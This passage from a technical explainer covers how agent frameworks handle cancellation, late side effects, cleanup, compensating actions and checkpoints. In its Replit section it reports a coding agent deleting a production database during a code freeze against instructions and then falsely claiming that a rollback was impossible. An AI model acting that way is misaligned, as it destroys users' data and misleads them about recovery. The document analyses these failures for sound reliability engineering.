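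The tests don't use a language model, because what happens after a stop depends on the framework's code. Each test is a small program with a tool that writes one log entry at the commit point, the moment after which the tool can't undo the action. For an email, this is when the tool hands the message over for delivery. The program starts the tool and then cancels the run or lets a deadline pass. The framework fails the test if the entry appears after the framework has reported the stop to the caller.

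| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | Deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | No late effect | No late effect with asynchronous tools; refuses the time limit for others |
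| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | Reports the timeout only after the effect lands |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Late effect | Late effect |

The first five are Python frameworks, and in all of them a tool running on a worker thread still took effect after the run was cancelled. Python has no safe way to kill a thread, so cancelling the run only ends the wait for the thread to finish. Python can deliver the cancellation to an asynchronous tool at marked points where its code pauses, such as while waiting for a reply. In the three Python frameworks with a result for asynchronous tools, the tool then stopped before its commit point.

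In LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, the tool call took effect despite the cancellation, even when the tool was asynchronous. JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, its form of asynchronous task, so the task continued after the framework acknowledged the cancellation.

Even in Python, an asynchronous tool is only safe to cancel before it has sent anything. If it has handed an email to the mail service and is waiting for confirmation, cancellation ends the wait, but the email still arrives. That email isn't an orphaned effect under Khan's definition, because the commit point came before the stop, but the developer is just as likely to believe it was never sent.

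The frameworks differ more on deadlines. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. The results for those two therefore describe a common workaround. CrewAI technically avoids an orphaned effect by keeping the caller waiting until the tool finishes. If the limit is 10 seconds and the tool takes 15 seconds to send an email, the timeout error would arrive after the email has been sent, and a caller who took the error to mean that it hadn't been sent would still be wrong.

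The OpenAI Agents SDK handles tools it can't interrupt most cleanly, by not allowing its time limit to be set on them. The developer finds this out while writing the program, and must then make the tool asynchronous or do without the limit.

Khan got the same results in at least three separate computing environments. The results show that late effects can happen, but don't measure how often they happen in real use. Public bug reports provide some outside support. One LangGraph user described part of a workflow that did not stop when cancelled, and a LlamaIndex user described a step that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. The second report seems to conflict with LlamaIndex's pass on the deadline test, so LlamaIndex's behaviour may depend on how the step is written.

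Newer versions seem to still have the main limitation. According to *Airlock* (2026), version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools at their next pause but doesn't stop synchronous ones. LangGraph 1.2.16 stops the worker behind a run, but a tool call may already have started. CrewAI 1.15.28 has no stop control, only limits on time and number of steps.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system for workflows that must survive crashes. Temporal delivers a cancellation through heartbeats, the regular signals a task sends to show it is still running. A task that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and committed nothing. The same task without heartbeats committed its effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative, so this is intended behaviour. Whoever writes the email tool therefore has to make it check for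 cancellation, ideally just before it hands the email over.

### Cancelling a call on another machine

A tool can also run on a remote server that the harness reaches through MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. To cancel a call, the harness sends the server a notice with the request's ID. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) describes support for cancellation as optional.

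According to *Cancellation*, the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Ruby library, the library never forces a tool to end. A long-running tool has to keep checking whether the request has been cancelled, and a tool that never checks will finish normally. The request and the cancellation notice may be travelling at the same time, but the harness's call ends with a "cancelled" error whatever order they arrive in, so the error shows only that the harness has stopped waiting.

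MCP also has the server withhold its response if a tool returns after the server has noticed the cancellation. This prevents an unexpected reply to the harness, but it may also discard the only message showing that the email was sent. Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects code editors to coding agents, handles this better. The receiver sends its normal response if it has already finished the request or doesn't cancel it, and a different response if it does cancel it, so a sender that keeps listening can tell whether the request was cancelled.

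According to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal for longer tasks, a client had no way to check the status of a tool call, so it could not find out whether the server had dropped it. MCP's *Tasks extension* addresses this by letting a server answer a call with a task handle, which identifies the task. The client can use the handle to request cancellation and then check the task's status. But the server decides for each call whether to issue a handle, so a client can't count on getting one.

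Without a handle, the harness has to look for the effect itself. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) gives agents reliability rules for this situation. An action may have succeeded despite a timeout or dropped connection, so the agent should check with whatever read tools it has before trying again. Some services take a while to show new data, so an empty result may only mean that the agent looked too soon. If the agent can't confirm what happened, it should report the operation as uncertain. After a stop, no agent is left to follow these rules, so the harness has to search the sent folder or ask the developer to.

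### Refusing calls from a run that has ended

A service can block late effects without interrupting the tool at all, by refusing calls from any run that has ended. Khan's version, SoundGate, is a separate program that every side effect must pass through. For the email it would work like this:

1. The harness gives the run an identifier, say run-482, and attaches it to every tool call that changes something.
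2. When the developer presses stop, the harness tells the gate that run-482 has ended and waits for the gate to confirm.
3. The harness then tells the developer that the run has stopped.
4. At 10:00:05 the email tool finishes the attachment and asks the gate for permission to send. The gate finds run-482 on its list of ended runs and refuses.

The thread still does its work, but the gate blocks the email. The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because if the harness notified the developer first, the email could go out after the notification but before the gate's update. In Khan's tests, the gate refused the late effects of cancelled runs in all six frameworks. In a separate customer-service test, the gate added about one millisecond to each change.

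Khan compares the method to fencing tokens, which distributed systems use to block a program that has lost its turn. Usually, each program gets a higher number than the one before it, and the service refuses any number lower than the highest it has received. Once run 483 has contacted the service, a late call from run 482 fails automatically. But if no new run follows the cancelled one, the service never receives a higher number, so someone has to notify the service that run 482 is over.

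A tool can bypass the gate by contacting the mail service directly, unless an administrator configures the operating system so that tools can reach the network only through the gate. The gate also can't recall anything it has already let through, so an email released just before the stop may still go out. As with a withdrawn approval, only a check by the receiving service, here the mail service, can prevent this.

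If a strict fence makes the gate refuse every further change from run-482, the gate will also refuse that run's request to withdraw the staged schema. The harness therefore has to clean up under a new identifier, with permission to do only the cleanup.

*Cordon* (2026) avoids some of these late effects by delaying anything irreversible. Its runtime puts such actions in an outbox and releases them only after it has checked the task as a whole. If the developer presses stop before the release, the harness can discard the email. But the agent can't use the results of an action that hasn't happened yet, such as a reply from the owner.

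### Child processes after a shutdown

An operating system can't safely end one thread of a program from outside, but it can kill an entire process, whatever the process is doing. Running each tool in its own process would therefore give the harness a more reliable way to stop the tool. The harness still has to find every process, since a coding agent may start test runners, browsers and other programs, each of which can start more.

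In *MemMux*, Muku (2026) measured what keeps running after a shutdown. Muku compared MemMux, Muku's own tool for running several coding agents on one computer, with tmux, a widely used terminal session manager, and a plain launcher that only starts each agent. The agents were scripted stand-ins, each with one child process that held some memory. Muku shut down each group in its launcher's normal way and counted the processes still running ten seconds later.

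| Launcher | Left with one agent | Left with ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain launcher | 1 process, 30.6 MiB | 10 processes, 303 MiB |
| tmux | None | None |
| MemMux | None | None |

The plain launcher killed each agent's main process and left its child running. When a parent process dies, the operating system assigns its children to another parent, so their connection to the agent disappears. MemMux avoids this by signalling the whole family of processes while the main one is still alive. If the main process has already exited, MemMux uses process IDs it recorded earlier.

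A smaller test with real agents gave the same result. Muku killed three Claude Code sessions mid-task. The plain launcher left behind three processes holding 525 MiB of memory, while tmux and MemMux left none. So for this kind of cleanup, a developer who already uses tmux gains nothing by switching to MemMux.

MemMux's advantage is in finding processes that detach from their agent while the agent is still running. It checks processes once a second and reports any that it previously saw under an agent but that no longer belong to one. It found all ten processes that Muku detached on purpose. But if a process detaches before MemMux first sees it, MemMux never connects it to the agent, however long the process runs. MemMux could miss the tunnel in the schema example this way if the command that opens the tunnel moves straight into the background.

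Muku suggests watching processes as they start, which would close that gap. Linux control groups, which manage a set of processes together, offer stronger containment, but they need special permissions and don't exist on macOS. None of these methods affects work on another machine. If the email tool has already sent its request, killing it only ends the process waiting for the answer.

### When has a run ended?

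Several duties in the schema example had "the end of the run" as their deadline. When a run has unfinished work, that could mean 10:00:02, when the agent could no longer choose an action, or 10:00:06, when nothing from the run could change any more.

The harness's status may not show whether the agent finished its task. In OpenHands, a coding-agent platform, a reply that contains text but no tool call sets the status to "finished". *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) points out that OpenHands therefore records a run as complete when the agent stops acting halfway through its task, although it has a separate status for stuck runs.

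*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) examines the same problem in benchmarks, which usually score the state at the moment the agent stops, called the endpoint. A result is final only once no later event can change it, meaning every relevant operation has succeeded, failed or been confirmed as cancelled. The idea comes from distributed computing, where every program can be idle while a message is still on its way to one of them.

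They demonstrated the difference by replaying fixed tool calls, again without a model. A local service accepted a request to write a value and carried it out immediately or after 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Scoring at the endpoint recorded a failure in all 150 delayed cases, although every write later succeeded. Waiting for the write gave the right answer each time. In a third version, the test program cancelled the pending writes and waited for confirmation, which it received in all 150 cases. The researchers chose the delays themselves, so the counts demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how many published scores are wrong.

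The second test is more relevant to cleanup. In all 150 delayed cases, a late write from one run replaced a value that the next run had already set up. The problem disappeared when the test program waited for the first run's write to finish before resetting the value. A harness that cleans up too early could have the same problem. If the agent's request for a second key is still in transit when the developer presses stop, the harness may find and revoke only the first key, and the second then appears after cleanup has finished.

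Benchmark designers seldom document what happens to unfinished work when a run stops. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public descriptions of ten benchmarks. Six did not explain it, two explained it partly, and the question did not apply to the other two because their tools finish before they return. One person classified the descriptions, and the benchmarks' private software may handle more than their documentation describes.

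For post-task duties, the stop should start the cleanup and the last settled effect should end it. In the schema example, the harness could proceed in this order:

1. At the stop, it blocks new changes from the run and asks every unfinished call to cancel.
2. It waits, up to a fixed limit, until each call has finished, failed or confirmed its cancellation.
3. It withdraws the staged change, closes the tunnel and revokes the key.
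4. It searches again for anything that appeared late, such as the second key.
5. It tells the owner what happened, including anything it couldn't establish.

The limit in step 2 is needed because a call may never return, and the key keeps working during the wait. If the run is doing damage, the harness should revoke the key immediately and accept a harder cleanup. Casheekar and Tangirala likewise warn that waiting for a final result can let harm continue.

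### What to tell the person who pressed stop

Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record, which resembles the harness's durable list of resources but also covers operations that may still change something after the endpoint. Each entry includes its latest status, such as "pending", "cancellation requested", "cancelled" or "unknown", and the evidence for it. Keeping "cancellation requested" separate from "cancelled" prevents the mistake in the email example, where the harness reported its own request as the outcome.

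*Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes cancellation signals to the tools that support them and records an outcome for every call it has started, so that no call is left open in the log. If a tool ignores the signal, though, an entry of "cancelled" would be premature, because the tool may still be running.

From such a record, the harness can give the developer one of three answers.

| Answer | What the harness needs to know | Message about the email |
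|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No call from the run can change anything any more | "Stopped. The email was not sent," or "Stopped. The email went out at 10:00:05." |
| Still finishing | At least one call is still running or hasn't confirmed its cancellation | "No new steps will start. The email may still go out." |
| Unknown | The harness can't find out what happened to a call | "No new steps will start. Check the sent folder to see whether the email went out." |

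At 10:00:02 the only accurate status is "still finishing". Four seconds later it can change to "stopped", if the harness kept listening to the thread. If the harness crashed in between, or the mail service doesn't respond, the status is "unknown" until somebody checks. Running the task again before that check could send the owner a second email.

A "Stopped" status also has to include what happened before the stop, since a developer who sees only that word will probably assume the email was never sent. Many people close the window right after pressing stop, so the harness needs another way to deliver the final answer, such as a notification or a message the next time the developer opens the program.

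## Undoing a half-finished booking with compensating actions

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight, a hotel room and a rental car. The airline and the hotel confirm, but the rental company has no cars left. The traveller has now paid for a flight and a room but can't make the trip without a car. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built the system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* around this example.

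If all three bookings were in a single database, an atomic transaction would prevent the problem, because none would take effect until all three could. But the airline, the hotel and the rental company run separate systems, and none will lock its records while an agent looks for a car. Even where systems can share a transaction, a long one can slow everyone else's work.

### Sagas

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long-running database transaction into short steps that each take effect immediately, and pairing every step with a compensating action. They called the sequence a saga.

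| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| T1: book the flight | C1: cancel the flight |
| T2: book the room | C2: cancel the room |
| T3: book the car | C3: cancel the car |

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) handles a failure at step Tj by running the compensating actions from C(j−1) down to C1. Here the car booking fails at step 3, so the system cancels the room and then the flight. It doesn't run C3, because the rental company never made the booking.

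The order of cancellation matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the agent had also bought extra luggage for the flight, cancelling the flight first might leave it without the reservation it needs to claim the luggage refund. The room and the flight don't depend on each other here, so either order would work.

Because each step takes effect immediately, other people can act on it before the system compensates. Suppose the agent takes the hotel's last room at 10:00 and cancels it at 10:05. Someone who searched at 10:02 found the hotel full and may have booked elsewhere, so the hotel may have lost a guest even though the room is free again. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) lists this early visibility among the ways in which compensation is weaker than a true atomic transaction. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, includes one remedy, a semantic lock, which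 marks a record as provisional to signal to other programs that it may change. An agent can't add such a lock to the hotel's system, so the hotel would have to offer it.

### SagaLLM: planning the compensations in advance

In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes the steps and their compensating actions before anything runs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer would have to anticipate every path it might take. In SagaLLM, a language model does this work instead. Chang and Geng illustrate it with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. Once a person has approved the itinerary, the system takes over:

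1. A model breaks the itinerary into steps (outbound flight, Berlin hotel, train, Cologne hotel, return flight) and works out which depend on which.
2. For each step, it specifies one agent to make the booking and another to compensate for it, and defines what they must log.
3. The system checks the whole workflow, including the compensations, and revises it until it passes.
4. A coordinator runs the steps in order. A separate validation agent checks each result before the system accepts it, for example to make sure that the total is still under $5,000.
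5. If a check fails, the coordinator uses the dependencies to find the affected bookings, runs their compensating actions in reverse and plans that part of the trip again. It returns to the person only if it can't find a plan that fits.

The dependencies between bookings let SagaLLM undo only part of a trip. If the Cologne hotel booking fails, the Berlin bookings can stay. Compensating actions can also reflect the details of a booking, so the one for a hotel follows the hotel's cancellation policy and returns the refund to the trip's budget.

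In SagaLLM, the model can specify the wrong compensating action. Perera and colleagues point out that SagaLLM relies on prompts to generate the code and to find both the operation that reverses each step and the inputs that operation needs. Chang and Geng leave formal verification of the generated compensation code to future work.

Chang and Geng's experiments provide little evidence about whether the compensations work, because the test problems are scheduling puzzles with no bookings to cancel. In one, friends have to reach a wedding in time for photographs after an accident slows traffic near the airport. Several models failed when they had to change the plan partway through. DeepSeek R1, for example, had a driver set out for the airport at about 1:00 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. A model that loses track of past events would be an unreliable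 record of its bookings, so Chang and Geng keep that record outside the model.

### RAC: compensating from a log

In RAC, code in the harness is responsible for compensating actions. A developer can add RAC to an existing agent without rewriting the agent, and Perera and colleagues built a version for the LangGraph framework. RAC records what the agent does and works out what to undo if something fails, rather than planning compensations before the trip. The paper describes this process in three algorithms.

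The tool interceptor wraps every tool call. Before sending the flight booking, it writes a record with the status "pending" to a persistent log. When the airline confirms, the interceptor adds the result, including the confirmation reference, and changes the status to "completed". It does the same for the room. When the car booking returns an error, the interceptor marks that record "failed" and calls the failure handler.

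The failure handler first tries to save the trip. If the error looks temporary, it waits and repeats the call. If that doesn't work, it prompts a model to find another suitable tool, perhaps one for a different rental company, and runs it. If no alternative works, it starts the rollback.

The rollback algorithm goes through the completed calls in the log, latest first. For each call, it finds the compensating tool, fills in the inputs and runs it. Here it uses the hotel's reference to cancel the room, then the airline's reference to cancel the flight. RAC then adds a summary of the failure and the cancellations to the agent's context. The agent can tell the traveller that nothing is still booked, or look for a different trip.

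The log determines what the rollback covers, so the agent can't forget to include the flight. RAC also writes each record before making the call, as a harness should when it requests a temporary key. But the published algorithms start a rollback only after RAC detects an error. If the harness crashes between booking the room and booking the car, a separate recovery program has to read the log and cancel the bookings.

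### Naming the compensating tool

RAC can't cancel a flight unless it knows which tool does that. It checks the developer's settings for the agent, then the description of the booking tool, and if neither helps, it prompts a model to choose. For tool descriptions, Perera and colleagues added an annotation to MCP. In shortened form it looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "annotations": {
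    "x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"
  }
}
```

The value must match the name of another tool on the same MCP server. The developer of the booking tool, who should know how to cancel a booking, adds this line once. Any agent that uses RAC can then rely on it. The line isn't part of the MCP standard, so a harness that doesn't support it would ignore it.

The annotation doesn't specify the inputs, so RAC may have to prompt a model to work out that the cancellation needs the confirmation reference from the booking. It also doesn't include the deadline for free cancellation, the fee, or what evidence would confirm the cancellation.

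Perera and colleagues describe RAC as deterministic, which is true of the log and the rollback order. But a model may still decide whether an error is temporary, which alternative to try, and which tool undoes which if nobody has supplied those pairs.

### Results from three runs per problem

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent, a LangGraph agent prompted with instructions and examples for recovering from failures, and SagaLLM. Most tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three runs per problem.

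The developers of a competing system tried to run SagaLLM's published code, but it failed, and the SagaLLM team did not reply to their message. The developers repaired it themselves by adding the step that starts the automated phase, updating prompts for a newer version of LangGraph and fixing errors in the code that SagaLLM generated. The results for SagaLLM therefore depend partly on a competitor's repairs, although the developers published the repaired code.

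The researchers wrote the three most relevant test problems themselves, and the prompts don't warn the agent what might go wrong. In P12, the agent schedules jobs on three machines that fail temporarily, so retrying works. In P13, the machines fail permanently, and the agent should stop without leaving anything behind. In P14, it books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and it has to cancel the first two. The table gives the number of successes in three runs. They repeated the tests with GPT-5.4 to see whether a stronger model would help.

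| Problem | Model | Plain agent | Prompted agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12, temporary failures | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| P12, temporary failures | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| P13, permanent failures | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| P13, permanent failures | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| P14, two bookings to cancel | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| P14, two bookings to cancel | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

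RAC did best overall, but P13 provides little evidence about compensation. Neither RAC nor SagaLLM compensated for anything on that problem with Gemini, and a version of RAC with hand-written pairs averaged 0.33 compensations per run. Agents mostly succeeded by giving up cleanly, and with GPT-5.4 the plain and prompted agents also did that every time.

P14 is the task closest to the half-finished trip, and RAC beat SagaLLM on it by a single run. Three runs are too few to show much, since an agent that succeeds half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The results list 15 compensations for RAC on P14, although the task needs only two. The agent may have rebooked the flights after each rollback, forcing RAC to cancel them again.

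RAC's failure on P14 with GPT-5.4 is more surprising because its code is supposed to cancel the bookings however well the model reasons. Perera and colleagues attribute the lower scores with GPT-5.4 to hallucinations and say that firm conclusions need more data. One possible cause is that in these tests RAC normally relied on a model to find the compensating tools and their inputs. Hand-written pairs would remove that dependence. Perera and colleagues tried them on P12 and P13 but report no result for P14, where the pairs would have mattered most.

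On five problems from REALM-Bench, a planning benchmark whose prompts describe the possible failures, almost every system succeeded. The systems differed mainly in how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and how much time they used. On one wedding-transport problem, SagaLLM used about 250,000 tokens and 646 seconds, compared with 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds for RAC. The plain agent also solved it, in 17 seconds. The reported results aren't fully consistent, since one table lists three successes out of three for RAC with Gemini on P6, the Thanksgiving dinner problem, and another lists one.

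Another benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service. It counts a run as successful if the agent completes the request or properly declines it. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs but completed the request in only 2%. RAC completed it in 99% but used about three-quarters more tokens.

SagaLLM also compensated unnecessarily. On P6 it ran 137 compensations, while the other systems solved the problem without any. When the researchers removed the limits on tokens and planning rounds for P13, it replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. With real bookings, each compensation could incur a cancellation fee or release a seat that is no longer available at the same price.

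### What a rollback can leave behind

If RAC can't find a compensating tool for a call, it treats the call as having no side effect. Perera and colleagues explain that a tool that only prints text has no "unprint" counterpart, and raising an error every time an agent used such a tool would interfere with normal work. But if the agent had also bought a train ticket through a tool that offers no refunds, RAC would skip the ticket during the rollback and could still report success, so the traveller would have no reason to check. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest letting the user decide or using a model to judge whether the tool has side effects. It would be safer to list every call that RAC skipped, unless the developer has marked the tool as harmless.

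A compensating action can also fail. As published, RAC's rollback algorithm stops at the first failure and returns an error report for the user. If the hotel's system is down, RAC never tries to cancel the flight. These two bookings are independent, so RAC could cancel the flight and report only the room. Stopping would make sense if the flight couldn't safely be cancelled before the room. The arc42 page recommends that the coordinator retry a failed compensation and alert an operator if it keeps failing. Like any cleanup that may run twice, the compensation must then be idempotent.

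Timeouts cause a further problem because the booking may have gone through anyway. If the car booking times out and RAC treats the error as temporary, retrying could reserve two cars. If the retries also fail, RAC rolls back only completed calls, so any car booked by the first attempt would stay booked. The first request could also arrive late, like the email from the cancelled run, after RAC has cancelled everything else.

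*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for such cases. It keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far. For the car, the rental company may have made or rejected the booking, or may still be processing it. The controller blocks any action that would break a safety rule in any of these situations, however unlikely. Unless the company recognises repeated requests, the controller would check the reservation or wait rather than repeat the booking. It is equally cautious with compensating actions, because a cancellation can time out too.

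Zhu and colleagues tested whether a planner's advice helps models choose among the permitted actions. With two locally run models, the number of tasks the system could certify as complete rose from 9 to 30 out of 58. All runs had the same safety check, so the difference came from the advice. But the researchers gave the controller a complete list of how each service might respond, including delays and the results of later attempts. An agent booking through an unfamiliar rental company wouldn't have such a list.

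The agent may also lose its permission to cancel. If it booked the flight with a token that expired after 15 minutes, and the car booking failed after 20, the airline would reject the cancellation. As after a cancelled run, the harness needs a separate permission for the cleanup, which here must last as long as the bookings can be cancelled. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory and state, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism, and none that measured how well an agent's outside effects could be rolled back after its authority had lapsed.

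RAC also rolls back everything, even though the traveller might prefer to keep the flight and the room and take a taxi. No log can show that preference. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work because it is hard to align with an agent's new plan without changing the agent's code. A simple improvement would be to ask the traveller before cancelling, if the cancellation deadlines allow it. SagaLLM's dependencies would help with this choice if the model has recorded them correctly.

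### STRATUS: allowing only what the system can undo

RAC looks for a way to undo an action after something fails, whereas *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) requires one before the action runs. STRATUS uses separate agents to detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services, and to undo repairs that don't work. The software rejects any command it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can. For instance, if the repair agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

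The repair agent works in batches of up to 20 commands. For each batch, STRATUS does the following:

1. It records the state of the system and calculates a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
2. The repair agent runs its commands. No other STRATUS agent may change anything during this time. Each command that changes something adds an entry to a stack, with the earlier state of the part it changed.
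3. STRATUS calculates the score again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent works through the stack from the latest entry to the earliest and restores each recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, the repair agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity score rises from 15 to 30. STRATUS reverses the commands and the score returns to 15. The undo agent follows the stack mechanically, so it doesn't need a model to determine what to reverse. It restores recorded states, which is closer to restoring a saved copy than to cancelling a booking.

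With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark and 9 of 18 in the ITBench benchmark. The best of the other agents solved 6 of 13 in AIOpsLab, but it was faster and cheaper, at 223 seconds and $0.21 per problem compared with 812 seconds and $0.88 for STRATUS.

The researchers then switched off parts of STRATUS on the AIOpsLab problems.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
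| Undo after a failed repair, then try again | 9 of 13 |
| Try again without undoing | 3 of 13 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |

The gap between three and nine suggests that undoing failed repairs helps the agent do its own job, as well as protecting other people from what it leaves behind. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that each failed repair made the system harder to fix. This fits the SWE-Residual results, in which agents completed fewer tasks when they inherited unfinished work.

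The ITBench result is less convincing. In eight problems, the planted fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected programs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting.

STRATUS guarantees that severity is no higher after a batch than before it. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues concede that this is difficult in practice, particularly when a command affects an outside system, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. They also describe any rise in severity during a batch as hidden, but they mean hidden from the other STRATUS agents. Two of their example repairs begin by shutting down every copy of a program, which customers could notice even if STRATUS later reverses it. Sagas have the same problem, since other customers could find the hotel's last room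 taken by a booking that is later cancelled.

The severity score can miss unfinished cleanup too. If the repair agent left a temporary key active, the key would not normally trigger an alert, break a service guarantee or make a machine unhealthy, so STRATUS would accept the repair and leave the key in place.

### Actions that nothing can offset

A travel agent built on the STRATUS rule would be safe but not very useful, because it couldn't buy a non-refundable ticket or send an email, and many trips need both. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule. Whoever writes the policy classifies each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and the agent needs explicit authorisation for anything non-compensable. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if undoing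 it would cost too much, and puts actions that change nothing in a separate class. The harness would then no longer treat a tool that prints text like a non-refundable ticket.

For the trip, the classification might look like this.

| Action | Can the agent offset it? | What the harness could do |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Nothing to offset | Allow it |
| Book a room with free cancellation until Friday | Yes, until Friday | Allow it and record the deadline |
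| Book a flight with a $90 cancellation fee | Partly | Allow it if the traveller has accepted the fee |
| Buy a non-refundable train ticket | No | Ask the traveller, and buy it last |
| Email the travel dates to a client | No, but a correction is possible | Wait until the other bookings are final |

The room becomes non-refundable on Friday. If the agent is still looking for a car on Thursday night, the harness has to cancel the room or ask the traveller whether to keep it. A fixed label that names only the cancellation tool isn't enough, because it can't trigger either action.

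Changing the order of the bookings can avoid much of the compensation. The arc42 page recommends putting an irreversible action at the saga's pivot, the point after which the system only goes forward, or after it, as a step that the system can safely retry. The agent could reserve the car and the room first, both with free cancellation, and then buy the ticket. If no car is available, the agent can still cancel everything it has booked. The fare may rise in the meantime, but probably by less than the price of an unusable ticket.

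The agent should send the email after the purchase, because cancelling the trip would not undo the email. The agent can send a correction, but the client may already have arranged a meeting around the dates in the first message. The harness can hold the email in an outbox, as Cordon does, until every booking is final. If the agent needs the client's reply to choose a flight, it can describe the dates as provisional so that the client knows to wait before arranging anything.

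## Restoring a saved state: the Replit database and coding-agent checkpoints

An agent has to cancel a flight through the airline because the airline holds the booking. If the platform that runs the agent also holds the data, it can restore a checkpoint without anyone having to find a compensating action for each change.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service where people create and run software by giving instructions to an agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change the software. Events then took this order:

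1. During the freeze, the agent deleted the production database, which held live company data.
2. Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his project, as Tom's Hardware reports, and asked the agent about it.
3. The agent admitted the deletion and told him that a rollback was impossible.
4. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. He posted about it on 18 July.
5. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the first changes.

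The three accounts differ mainly on the rollback.

| Source | On the deletion | On the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin | Replit deleted the entire database during a freeze | It worked |
| The agent | It had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show changes first | Impossible, because it had destroyed every version of the database |
| Masad | An agent in development deleted production data, which "should never be possible" | Replit was improving it |

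SFist (2025) describes the agent's admission, based on Lemkin's screenshots, and LatestLY reproduces posts by Lemkin and Masad. The agent's claim that it "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, because the model produced it afterwards in reply to an accusing question. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which fits his own post if he started the rollback himself.

A day earlier, Lemkin had complained that the agent made unrequested changes, overwrote code and invented data. The Stack notes that he still seemed at first to believe the agent's claim about the rollback, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverted database changes. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

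The platform held the saved copies and could restore them without the agent's help. The agent did not help with the recovery, and it made a false statement that could have stopped Lemkin from trying. One incident can't show how often agents misreport, but whatever the rate, a platform could avoid relying on the agent for this step by showing the user its own list of restore points after a destructive operation.

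Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that recovery shouldn't depend on the agent, because the confusion that caused the damage also affects the repair. His second example is a since-deleted user report about Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that the command had failed, and then lost the user's files by moving them one by one to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to reverse this, it searched for the files in that folder. An agent may still be useful for explaining what it was trying to do, but it can't establish what is recoverable if it is mistaken about what it did.

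Masad offered Lemkin a refund. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones automatically, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now restores the database only if the user selects it, and then only the development database. Restoring the production database to an earlier time takes a separate procedure. Separating the databases should make it harder for agents to reach customers' data, but a user in Lemkin's position would have to find the production procedure, possibly while the agent insists that the data can't be recovered.

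### What four coding agents save

The table compares checkpoints in four products, using documentation from Anthropic, Cursor, Google and Microsoft.

| Product | What it saves | When | Changes made by shell commands | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that its editing tools change | Before each user prompt | Generally not covered | The user can restore the code, the conversation or both |
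| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gemini CLI | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | When the user approves a tool that modifies files, if the user has switched checkpoints on | A restore reverts them in project files, but only back to a checkpoint that an approved file tool triggered | Goes back to the same point |
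| VS Code | Files affected by a request | Before each chat request | Missing from the list of edits that the user can undo | The user can edit an earlier request and send it again |

A staff reply in the support thread *Cursor 3* describes Cursor's checkpoint timing. Microsoft describes VS Code's snapshots and warns in *Review and revert agent changes* that changes made by terminal commands and scripts don't appear among the edits to review.

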